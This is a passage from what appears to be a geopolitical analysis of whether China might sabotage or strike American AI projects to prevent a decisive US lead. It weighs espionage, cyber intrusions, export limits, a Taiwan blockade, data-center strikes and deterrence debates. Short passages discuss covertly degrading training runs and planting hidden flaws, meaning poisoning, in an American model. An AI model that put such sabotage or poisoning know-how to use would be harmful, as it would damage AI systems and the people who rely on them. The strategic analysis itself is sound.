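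Intentions are even harder to judge. According to Morris and colleagues, three researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology complained in December 2025 that analysts who warn of attacks pay too much attention to what an adversary does and too little to how it thinks. They proposed studying how the adversary sees its situation, its motives and its ability to act. This is sensible, but an American president might not decide what to do with AGI until the United States had it.

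The PLA could also make the opposite mistake and see a decisive lead that did not exist. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 percent chance that the United States is about to gain one, and that Chinese intelligence would raise the alarm in 80 percent of the years when this was true and 20 percent of the years when it was not. Only about 17 percent of the alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but most warnings will be false if the event is rare and the evidence is poor. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned with RAND, asks whether this ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one.

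Politics inside the PLA could distort its estimate of the US lead in either direction. After years of purges, an officer may not want to tell Xi that China has fallen badly behind, especially while the state press reports that the gap is the smallest on record. Another officer may exaggerate the American threat to protect a program.

The PLA's warning time would also depend on how the United States used its lead. If the United States used AGI to design new aircraft or missiles, it would have to test and build them, and China would probably have years to notice. A system that could find Chinese missiles might need only new software for satellites already in orbit. A lead in cyberattack might need no new equipment, and the PLA might not learn of it until its own networks failed.

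## The forms of early action that the doctrine favors

A Chinese government that feared an American lead in AI could respond in many ways before it considered an attack, and China already does some of these things for other reasons. This section compares the options on four criteria: how well each fits PLA doctrine, whether China could deny or undo it, how much it would reduce the US lead, and how likely it is to start or widen a war. The ratings are rough, and those for the effect on the US lead are mostly inference, because Chinese writers hardly discuss these measures in public as ways to hold back American AI.

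| Measure | Fit with PLA doctrine | Deniable or reversible? | Effect on a US lead in AI | Risk of escalation | Useful to China without AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, copying models, foreign computing | Loose, but matches China's past conduct | Deniable | Narrows it for a time | Low | Yes |
| Hidden access to US infrastructure | Strong | Deniable until used | None until used, then a short delay | Low if unused, high if used | Yes |
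| Limits on mineral exports | Loose | Reversible | Small for models, larger for weapons and robots | Low | Yes |
| Deterrent signals and more nuclear weapons | Strong | Signals are reversible, new forces mostly not | None, but limits what the lead can achieve | Moderate | Yes |
| Pressure on Taiwan's chip industry | Strong for a blockade, none for chips as the aim | Partly reversible | Large but slow | Very high | Yes, if it brings unification |
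| Opening attack on US military networks | Strongest | Jamming is reversible, missile strikes are not | Weakens military use, not the laboratories | Very high | Yes, in a war over Taiwan |
| Strikes on data centers in the United States | Very weak | Only a cyberattack is deniable | Perhaps months of delay | Extreme | Hardly |

The measures that best fit the campaign manuals would do little harm to American laboratories, and the manuals offer little support for measures that might set the laboratories back. The PLA would not carry out all of these measures, since Chinese companies copy models and the commerce ministry controls mineral exports.

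### Espionage, copying and rented computers

Besides smuggling chips and distilling American models, Chinese developers rent computers from foreign cloud companies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of AI supply chains, calls these workarounds a partial solution. Theft happens as well. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about its AI computing systems. Ding was also starting his own company in China, so the case is better evidence that such secrets leak than that the Chinese state organizes the leaks.

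PLA textbooks treat spying on foreign networks as a normal peacetime activity, but this refers to military networks. China's history is a stronger reason to expect spying in response to a US lead in AI, because China responded to each earlier American lead by trying to build or acquire something similar.

Stealing a finished model would close the gap only temporarily. Suppose China is seven months behind, steals the best American model, and then progresses half as fast as the American laboratories because it has fewer chips. After 14 months it would be seven months behind again. Having fewer chips would also limit how many copies of the stolen model China could run, which matters if the advantage of AGI comes from running a million copies at once.

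Espionage carries a low risk of escalation because governments spy on each other constantly and almost never fight over it. In its August report, CNAS recommended that the United States likewise prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets there first. A stolen or copied model is useful to China even if AGI never arrives, since it can write software or help design a drone. But espionage may work least well when China needs it most, because a laboratory that believed it had a decisive system would probably guard it closely and might never release it, which would leave Chinese companies nothing to distill.

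### Hidden access to American infrastructure

In February 2024 the NSA (2024), the American electronic intelligence agency, and its partners announced that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The hackers had been inside some of them for years. According to a fact sheet from CISA (2024), the agency that helps protect civilian networks, they were preparing to carry out "disruptive or destructive cyber activity" in a major crisis or war with the United States.

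The American agencies have direct evidence of the intrusions, but they inferred the purpose from the hackers' targets and behavior, which do not look like ordinary espionage. The inference is persuasive, since targets such as water utilities hold little useful intelligence. China publicly denies involvement. According to The Wall Street Journal, however, Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans present took this as a tacit admission. In their 2026 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies did not name Volt Typhoon, as BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out, but they still called China the most active cyber threat to American infrastructure.

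This conduct fits PLA writing. Thomas reviewed two decades of it and found that officers expected the first battles in cyberspace to decide who holds the initiative, which favors having access before a war begins. A 2001 article in the journal *China Military Science* argued that struggle short of war was only an extension of war. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the US military thinks China would use the access to slow decisions in Washington and keep American forces from deploying, which would make the access preparation for a war in Asia.

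It is conjecture that China would use this access against AI companies. A hacker who can shut down part of a power grid can presumably shut down the data centers that depend on it. But a week without power would delay the training of a model by little more than a week, because developers regularly save their progress. The attack would also lead defenders to search everywhere for intruders, and China might lose access that it had spent years gaining. A PLA planner would therefore have a strong reason to save that access for a conflict over Taiwan.

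The access may be useful even if China never uses it. Thomas lists "information deterrence" among the methods PLA writers discuss for making an opponent submit without a fight. Once Americans know that Chinese hackers may be able to turn off their water, they have another reason to hesitate in a crisis, whether or not Beijing wanted them to find out.

### Limits on critical minerals

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in radars and some chips. It stopped shipping rare earths to Japan for several weeks in 2010 during a dispute over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) islands, although it denied imposing an embargo. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs. The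 following month Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets.

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further and announced that it would review case by case any export of controlled rare earths for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. In November, after Trump met Xi, Beijing suspended the rule for a year. This licensing rule from a civilian ministry is one of the few official Chinese measures that explicitly target other countries' military AI.

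The campaign manuals have little to do with economic pressure through export licenses, though Chinese writers on war control expect leaders to combine economic measures with military ones. This pressure is attractive mainly because a government can tighten licenses gradually and loosen them within days. It also suits many disputes besides AI, such as the tariff fight.

Chinese limits on mineral exports would probably do little to stop an American laboratory from training a better model. An AI processor contains only tiny amounts of the restricted metals, and an export ban can't take away processors already installed in a data center. Rhodium finds that China's strongest hold is over magnets, batteries and raw materials, which matter most for robots, drones and vehicles. The limits could therefore make it harder for the United States to build large numbers of machines that use a better model.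 That could constrain an American lead, but the constraint would weaken as other countries opened mines and refineries. Japan bought roughly nine-tenths of its rare earths from China before the 2010 dispute and about 60 percent a decade later.

### Deterrent signals and a larger nuclear force

China could also accept that the United States will have better AI and try to make Washington afraid to use it. Its nuclear forces have been growing quickly. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), an article based on Chinese sources, puts the arsenal at about 620 warheads. Since 2020, China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles. According to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*, a draft Pentagon report said China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. The Chinese embassy replied that China kept its forces at the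 minimum its security required.

Zhang dates the decision on the buildup's scale to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, years before ChatGPT, and attributes it mainly to China's long-standing fear of an American first strike backed by missile defenses. The buildup therefore should not be read as a response to AGI, though that fear would also grow if AI made American weapons better. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

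In the earlier example, AI that let American forces destroy 99 of 100 mobile missiles left China an even chance of hitting an American city. With 300 missiles and the same odds, three would survive, and the chance that at least one hit a city would be about 88 percent. Building more missiles is a simple answer to better American AI. It works less well if the AI has found a flaw that reveals where every missile is, because the extra ones are just as easy to find. Fear of such a flaw would push China toward launching on warning, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

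Signals can supplement the weapons. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific, the first full-range test of that type of missile. Nothing in the public record connects the test with AI. China's clearest statement about AI and nuclear weapons was a cooperative one in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing has not publicly threatened force over the American AI program.

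A threat meant to stop the United States from building AGI would be hard to make credible because Washington would need to know what it must not do, and no clear threshold marks when it has become too capable. A threat to respond to a particular use of AI is clearer. For instance, China could say that it would treat interference with its nuclear command network as the start of a nuclear attack. PLA writers already value threats of this sort, and cyber and space weapons let China make some of them without threatening to use nuclear weapons first.

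Low-yield nuclear weapons would give China more choices between a warning and an all-out attack. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the Pentagon's judgment that these warheads would meet a long-standing PLA wish to make limited nuclear counterstrikes and control escalation. However, a nuclear exchange might not stay limited. The buildup would be useful to China both in a war over Taiwan and in a world with AGI, so its leaders can fund the buildup before they settle their view of AI.

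### Taiwan's chip industry

Chinese pressure could do the most damage to American AI through Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors) in 2022, and South Korea had the rest. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 percent by 2032 as the American share rose from zero to 28 percent. AI depends on Taiwan even more than these figures suggest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's.

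Chip production has begun to shift to the United States. TSMC started volume production in Arizona in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia showed the first silicon wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. At that point, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. As long as that is the case, the Arizona factory would be of limited use during a blockade of Taiwan.

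In 2024 the PLA rehearsed striking American forces in the Pacific and blocking access to key ports, according to a Pentagon assessment quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). PLA textbooks also treat a blockade as a standard campaign. But the purpose in both the exercises and the textbooks is to subdue Taiwan. The idea that China would blockade the island to slow American AI is an inference that neither directly supports.

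A blockade might stop Taiwan's chip plants within weeks, even without an attack on them. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. American AI companies would hardly notice at first, because the chips already in their data centers would keep running and some new ones would be on their way. Shortages would spread over the following months as those deliveries ran out.

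A year without chips from Taiwan could leave American companies with 45 percent less computing power than they had expected. This assumes that their computing power would normally double in a year and that nine-tenths of the new chips come from Taiwan, so without those chips it would grow by only 10 percent. The shortage would continue long after the first year because new plants elsewhere take years to build.

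China would also lose a great deal in a conflict over Taiwan. Its factories put Taiwanese chips into phones and computers sold worldwide, and TSMC also makes the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allows China to buy. Chinese AI developers would have to rely on domestic processors, which are less capable and in short supply. Still, China has spent years preparing to do without foreign chips, while the United States is not prepared to lose access to Taiwan's. The 2026 US threat assessment forecasts that a conflict would severely disrupt American access to chip technology, according to The Washington Times (2026). It also finds that Beijing would prefer to unify with Taiwan without force.

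Even a complete cutoff would not take away an existing lead. American companies could keep copies of their trained models and run them on chips installed years earlier, and American researchers could keep improving their methods. If AI were doing much of the research by then, the lead might keep growing on a fixed stock of chips. China would also not close the gap in computing power quickly. If the United States had twenty times as much, China would have to double its computing power every year for more than four years to catch up, even if American computing power did not grow.

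To prevent a decisive US lead in AI, China would have to act well before the lead appeared, when its leaders would be least sure that it was coming. They would risk war with the United States for an advantage they might not need. Seizing Taiwan's chip plants would not solve the problem, because the plants rely on foreign machines, materials and engineers and would probably stop working soon after an invasion.

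China would still seek unification with Taiwan without AGI, so chips may matter mainly as an additional consideration in a decision about the island. They could weigh for or against acting, since action could damage American AI but also ruin a chip industry that Beijing hopes to own.

### An opening attack on American military networks

PLA texts support a strike on American satellites, data links and command posts at the start of a war over Taiwan far more fully than any other form of early attack. Military AI would probably be among the targets, though that is an inference from the theory. Thomas thinks PLA attention may be moving slightly toward defeating an enemy's algorithms, but he expects sabotage of the wider system to remain important.

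China has rehearsed attacks on American forces and has weapons it could use to carry them out. Some of these attacks would be easier to reverse than others. Jamming ends when the jammer is switched off, but destroying a satellite is permanent and creates debris that may hit other satellites. Being able to deny responsibility for an attack would matter little once missile strikes had begun.

The attack would have a narrow effect on the US lead in AI. It might stop American commanders from using AI for two critical days, but the laboratory that built the AI could continue its work afterward. The lead might even grow in the long run, because a country at war would probably give its laboratories more money and fewer restrictions, as the United States did for nuclear physics after Pearl Harbor.

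This option does not depend on AGI. PLA officers wanted to blind American forces in the 1990s, when military AI was primitive, and they would still want to if AI progress stopped. However, the United States might come to rely more on AI in combat, which would make attacking that AI more valuable. A Chinese attack on an American military AI system during a Taiwan war would therefore be poor evidence that China had gone to war over AI.

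### Strikes on data centers in the United States

The only recent attacks on large data centers were Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The Associated Press reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires did more damage (Chan, 2026). The disruption seemed local and limited. An American computing professor told the agency that Amazon arranges its services so that losing one data center hardly matters, but that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity.

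Iran's strikes did lasting damage to Amazon's data centers. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Yet most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or other copies. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again in July, but according to Tom's Hardware, the strike seems not to have affected Amazon's services because Amazon had already moved its customers.

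Drones can evidently put a commercial data center out of action for half a year, but the work done there can survive. An AI laboratory might have more trouble recovering than a bank, because training a leading model takes many thousands of closely connected chips and few companies have that many idle. The laboratory would still have its saved models, so it would mainly lose time.

An attack on American soil would differ politically from Iran's strikes on data centers. *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported that Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader. Iran was already at war with the United States, and its targets were in small neighboring countries. China would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power, and if it did so to stop AGI, it would be starting the war. Iran's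 conduct is a better guide to what might happen to American-owned data centers in other Asian countries during a Taiwan war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East.

China has more means to attempt a strike on the United States than it once did. According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon now lists a version of China's DF-27 missile as conventionally armed, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. That range covers Hawaii and Alaska but not most of the continental United States. An American officer watching a longer-range missile approach could not be sure that its warhead was conventional. Neither the missile's existence nor anything in the PLA textbooks shows that China has considered using such weapons on a data center.

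The likely gain also looks modest. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every year, a strike that destroys a fifth of it would set the laboratory back about four months, and one that destroys half would set it back a year. China might use that time to catch up, but American companies would rebuild in better-protected places, and their government would no longer treat AI as a commercial race.

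A covert cyberattack would be easier to deny than a missile strike, and Chinese leaders would probably prefer it if they ever acted directly against an American AI company in peacetime. Large training runs often fail because of faulty chips or software, so a laboratory might at first mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. The attack would avoid an immediate war only while the Americans remained unsure who was responsible. The attackers would therefore have to keep the damage small enough to look like an accident, and the resulting short delay would do little to reduce a lead that was growing every month.

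## Does the doctrine support a first strike over AI?

PLA doctrine clearly supports early attacks once China is at war over Taiwan, but nothing in it tells China to start a war to stop American AI. Anyone who expects such a war has to combine the doctrine with claims about AI, nuclear risk and the Party's leaders. Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Chinese leaders would see the US lead in time to act.
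2. The lead would be decisive, or they would firmly believe so.
3. Waiting would make China's position worse.
4. An attack would remove the lead or delay it.
5. China could bear the cost, including the risk of nuclear war.
6. PLA doctrine and the Party's leaders would treat the lead as an offense already committed.

The conclusion depends on all six steps being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26 percent. The real figure could be higher because some steps make others more likely. For example, a leader who thinks the lead is decisive will also tend to think that waiting is dangerous. But a reader can find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

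### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting attacks on AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction."

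The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a government does not launch a nuclear attack because its victim could still destroy it afterward. In the AI version, a government would not race for dominance because its rivals would wreck the project before it was finished, rather than retaliate afterward. The rivals might begin by covertly degrading a training run and escalate to destroying data centers.

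In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think the activity that most deserves sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They argue that racing for superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. An attack on a project that has not yet produced a weapon is preventive by the usual definitions, but Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemptive because they think states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to justify an attack as active defense, though no published Chinese text does so.

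Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and visible, and everyone usually knows who is responsible. AI progress has no such moment, and a country could creep toward superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because sabotage does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who did it. They say a better parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is weak evidence of what China would dare do to the United States, which has them.

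Mazarr, a RAND strategist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this scheme makes striking first the normal way to keep order. Each side would have to watch the other's laboratories for a danger it could not define. A side that thought it could finish its AI work before being attacked would also have a reason to hurry.

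Hendrycks and his coauthors explain well why a country that is behind might want to sabotage the leader. The critics are more persuasive on whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Neither side relies much on Chinese sources. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney rewrites the argument from China's point of view and estimates the probability of each step. He gives a 70 percent chance that Beijing would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. The chance of the first two is 42 percent, which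 seems high for a government that has never attacked the source of a rival's technological lead. However, Delaney counts cyberattacks as action, so his figure is not a forecast of war.

### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more skeptical in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables that affect whether a state will attack to prevent a shift in power: what kind of shift its leaders expect, how well force would work, what its downsides would be, and whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making extreme demands without fighting.

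Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to excerpts in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a cofounder of Anthropic (Clark, 2025), they think the danger rises if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and rises further if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

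They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, so if the United States were ahead, it would be the more likely attacker. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons and defenses because of it, while a country without AGI would have to risk an attack based on a forecast. The finding is only partly reassuring about China, because if Chinese leaders expected Washington to defend its monopoly by force, they would have another reason to act before it had one.

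### Seeing the lead in time

A fast enough breakthrough would leave China no time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of mutual sabotage, suggests that AI systems might improve themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, which would give rivals a chance to notice. Delaney also thinks China would probably notice, because American laboratories are poorly protected against spies.

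A first strike would also require AI progress to fall within a fairly narrow range of speeds, because China would miss very fast progress and would keep up with slow progress, leaving no decisive lead. Delaney thinks a speed in between is likely, but says influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore put its efforts into other designs and be taken by surprise if the skeptics are wrong.

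It is also easier to find out what a laboratory has built than what it will do. A spy can copy a model's test scores, but the laboratory itself may not know whether the model could help find submarines, and the navy may need a year of trials to find out. Beijing would therefore probably learn of a large technical lead in time to act, but it is much less likely to learn in time that the lead would be decisive.

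### How decisive the lead would be

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would have to test its discoveries and factories would have to make its products, so the benefits might take years to reach an army. If he is right, Chinese leaders would never face a single moment when they had to act or submit. He notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking also describe a gradual contest.

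The usual reply is that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. Leading American developers say much the same. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Chinese analysts can read these statements too, and whether China attacks depends on what its leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think most policymakers, having no experience of superintelligence, would dismiss such talk as science fiction, and that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war.

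A decisive advantage also might not mean the end of the Party. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets the United States win any confrontation from one that lets it win with almost no damage to itself. He thinks even a country with an early superintelligence might leave an enemy able to launch dozens of warheads. An American president who expected to lose several cities might force China to give up its claim to Taiwan, but would probably not try to overthrow the Chinese government. China's case for risking nuclear war is strongest if its leaders fear the Party will be overthrown, and the US lead could be very large without making that fear reasonable.

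### Whether waiting makes things worse

A first strike makes sense only if China expects to do worse by holding back. American promises may do little to change that expectation. Delaney points out that the United States has pursued regime change before and that, once it had a decisive advantage, other countries would have little power to make it keep its promises. He discusses the idea of Washington designing its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself.

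China's main reason to wait is that it could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China has the world's second-strongest AI industry, so it has much more hope. That hope would fade if China could no longer get enough chips to run the models it copied or stole.

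China also has reason to wait because it cannot take back an attack on a project that turns out to be harmless. If Beijing holds back this year, it can still attack next year with better information, but the United States could use that year to protect its data centers. China would have reason to act early only if waiting hurt its chance of success more than the added information helped its decision, and its leaders might find it hard to judge either.

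### What an attack could achieve

American AI projects are vulnerable today. Their data centers are too large and hot to move underground easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax laboratory security and fragile chip supply chains. Mazarr replies that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

An attack on buildings would not destroy what people know. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI improves partly through better algorithms and hardware, so sabotage would slow progress but not stop it permanently. A delay would help China only if it used the time to catch up or negotiate. Delaney thinks Washington would probably escalate if China raced ahead with its own AI while sabotaging America's.

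He suggests a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might be afraid to use it. This resembles the data poisoning that PLA writers discuss. It also takes few resources, though a public claim would reveal who was responsible and prompt American engineers to look for the flaw.

At the other extreme, Delaney estimates that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years. Such a strike would break China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and Washington would almost certainly treat it as a nuclear attack.

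Analysts disagree about whether the United States should make its AI projects harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centers out, hardening them and building spares, so that nobody expects an attack to work. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that some kinds of hardening would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Both could be right, because a well-protected program would be a poor target once it was complete, but while it was being built China might feel it had to act soon or not at all.

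### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these judgments combine. It scores outcomes for China from zero, meaning permanent subordination to the United States, to one, meaning complete security.

Suppose that waiting is worth 0.30 to China and that an attack has a 0.4 chance of success. Success would leave China at 0.6 and failure at 0.2, so the attack is worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 before subtracting the losses it would cause China. Attacking is better than waiting only if those losses are less than 0.06. That margin may be enough for covert sabotage but not for open war.

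| Assumption | Waiting | Attack, before costs | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Leaders believe the lead is decisive, so waiting is worth only 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Sabotage small enough to hide has only a 0.2 chance of success | 0.30 | 0.28 | It never pays |

Changing one belief makes China willing to accept nearly three times the losses. Burdette and Demelash therefore put great weight on expectations about AGI, even though they think war is unlikely.

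The effect may be smaller than the table suggests. If the lead is decisive, China would still face it after a failed attack, along with an angry opponent. If belief in a decisive lead also cuts the value of a failed attack from 0.2 to 0.1, attacking is worth 0.30, and China is better off attacking only if the harm it suffers from doing so subtracts less than 0.10 from that value.

The last row reflects the need to keep covert sabotage small. With the original values for success and failure, an attack with less than a one-in-four chance of working is worse than waiting, even if launching it carries no penalty of its own.

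### The risk of nuclear war

The same numbers can show how much nuclear risk China might accept. Suppose nuclear war is worth minus one, as far below subordination as complete security is above it, and the attack has no other downsides. With waiting at 0.30, the attack makes sense only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 4 percent. If waiting is worth only 0.20, the limit rises to about 12 percent. But many people would put nuclear war much lower on the scale. At minus five, with waiting back at 0.30, the limit is about 1 percent. Few leaders could be confident that bombing American territory carried so small a risk of nuclear war.

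Even a cyberattack could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left that option open if the attack did enough damage. They think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving explosively fast.

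The Cuban missile crisis also shows why leaders might look for something short of an attack. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes his military chiefs wanted, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also had aerial photographs of the missile sites to show his allies, while Chinese leaders might have no evidence as clear to show theirs.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is mainly a mathematical model of the race to build AGI, but it compares that race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike benefits the attacker only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*. Here *p* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of the attack. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 when *p* is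 0.9, but 910 when *p* is 0.1.

The model of the AGI race lacks this restraint because it assumes that a country with AGI completely dominates its rival, which then has no credible second strike. This describes the world after the United States has used AGI to disarm China. A Chinese attack to prevent AGI would come earlier, while the American nuclear arsenal was still intact and *p* was close to zero. The assumption helps explain why China might fear losing the race, but it gives no reason to think that China could safely start a war.

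### What the game models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses game theory to model two rational countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up by taking fewer precautions. If being first is worth more than the added risks, the countries are likely to speed up, even though both might be better off if neither did. The model does not include the option of attacking the other country.

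*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds the option of sabotage. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Later versions add "wonder weapons," repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible when Root includes shared dangers, such as losing control of AI.

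In the basic game, with payoffs invented for illustration, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Sabotage is therefore the better choice whether a country expects the other to cooperate (4 instead of 3) or to commit sabotage (1 instead of 0).

Now suppose that mutual sabotage leads to nuclear war and gives each side a payoff of minus 10. If a country expects sabotage, its best reply is to put up with it, because 0 is better than minus 10. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Neither side does best by always attacking, and the outcome depends on which side convinces the other that it will not back down.

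The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable model of espionage and minor cyberattacks, which both countries can survive, while the game of chicken better fits strikes on data centers. Game theory alone cannot establish which game Chinese leaders think they are playing. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the benefits and risks of AGI the same way. This is doubtful because Beijing seems much less convinced of AGI's importance than many people in Washington.

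### Whether a lead counts as an offense

Building a better AI model in California is not among the triggers China recognizes for using force, even in the broad political sense that the PLA's textbooks use for Taiwan.

An official who wanted to justify a first strike could still cite some Party language. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Central Committee listed safeguarding "national sovereignty, security, and development interests" among the Party's increasingly arduous tasks. A US lead in AI that threatened to hold back China's economy permanently would harm its development interests. But the phrase is standard, and the Party was discussing discipline and corruption, not AI. American chip controls have already harmed Chinese development, and China responded with trade measures and by building up its own chip industry.

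If China meant to treat an American bid for superintelligence as an attack, it would have a strong reason to warn Washington beforehand, because a secret threat cannot deter anyone. As far as the public record shows, it has not done so. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms can change quickly once leaders grasp the stakes. Their example is mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

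But if the United States used its AI lead against China, for example to break into China's nuclear command network or help Taiwan's government declare independence, Chinese leaders could justify a first strike by citing an act that their doctrine already covers, even if they felt desperate because of the lead itself.

### Who would decide

The Party's leaders would decide whether to attack, and in practice Xi would have the most say as chair of the Central Military Commission. In 2026 he removed the two generals best placed to argue with him about a war.

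They were Zhang Youxia, the CMC's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. China announced investigations into both men in January, according to Singapore broadcaster CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). They lost their seats on the state version of the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo expelled them from the Party on 21 September, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in October.

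Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that investigators found the two generals had formed "self-serving cliques," taken huge bribes, and been disloyal and dishonest to the Party. Outsiders cannot check these findings. Nothing in the public record suggests that the generals disagreed with Xi about AI.

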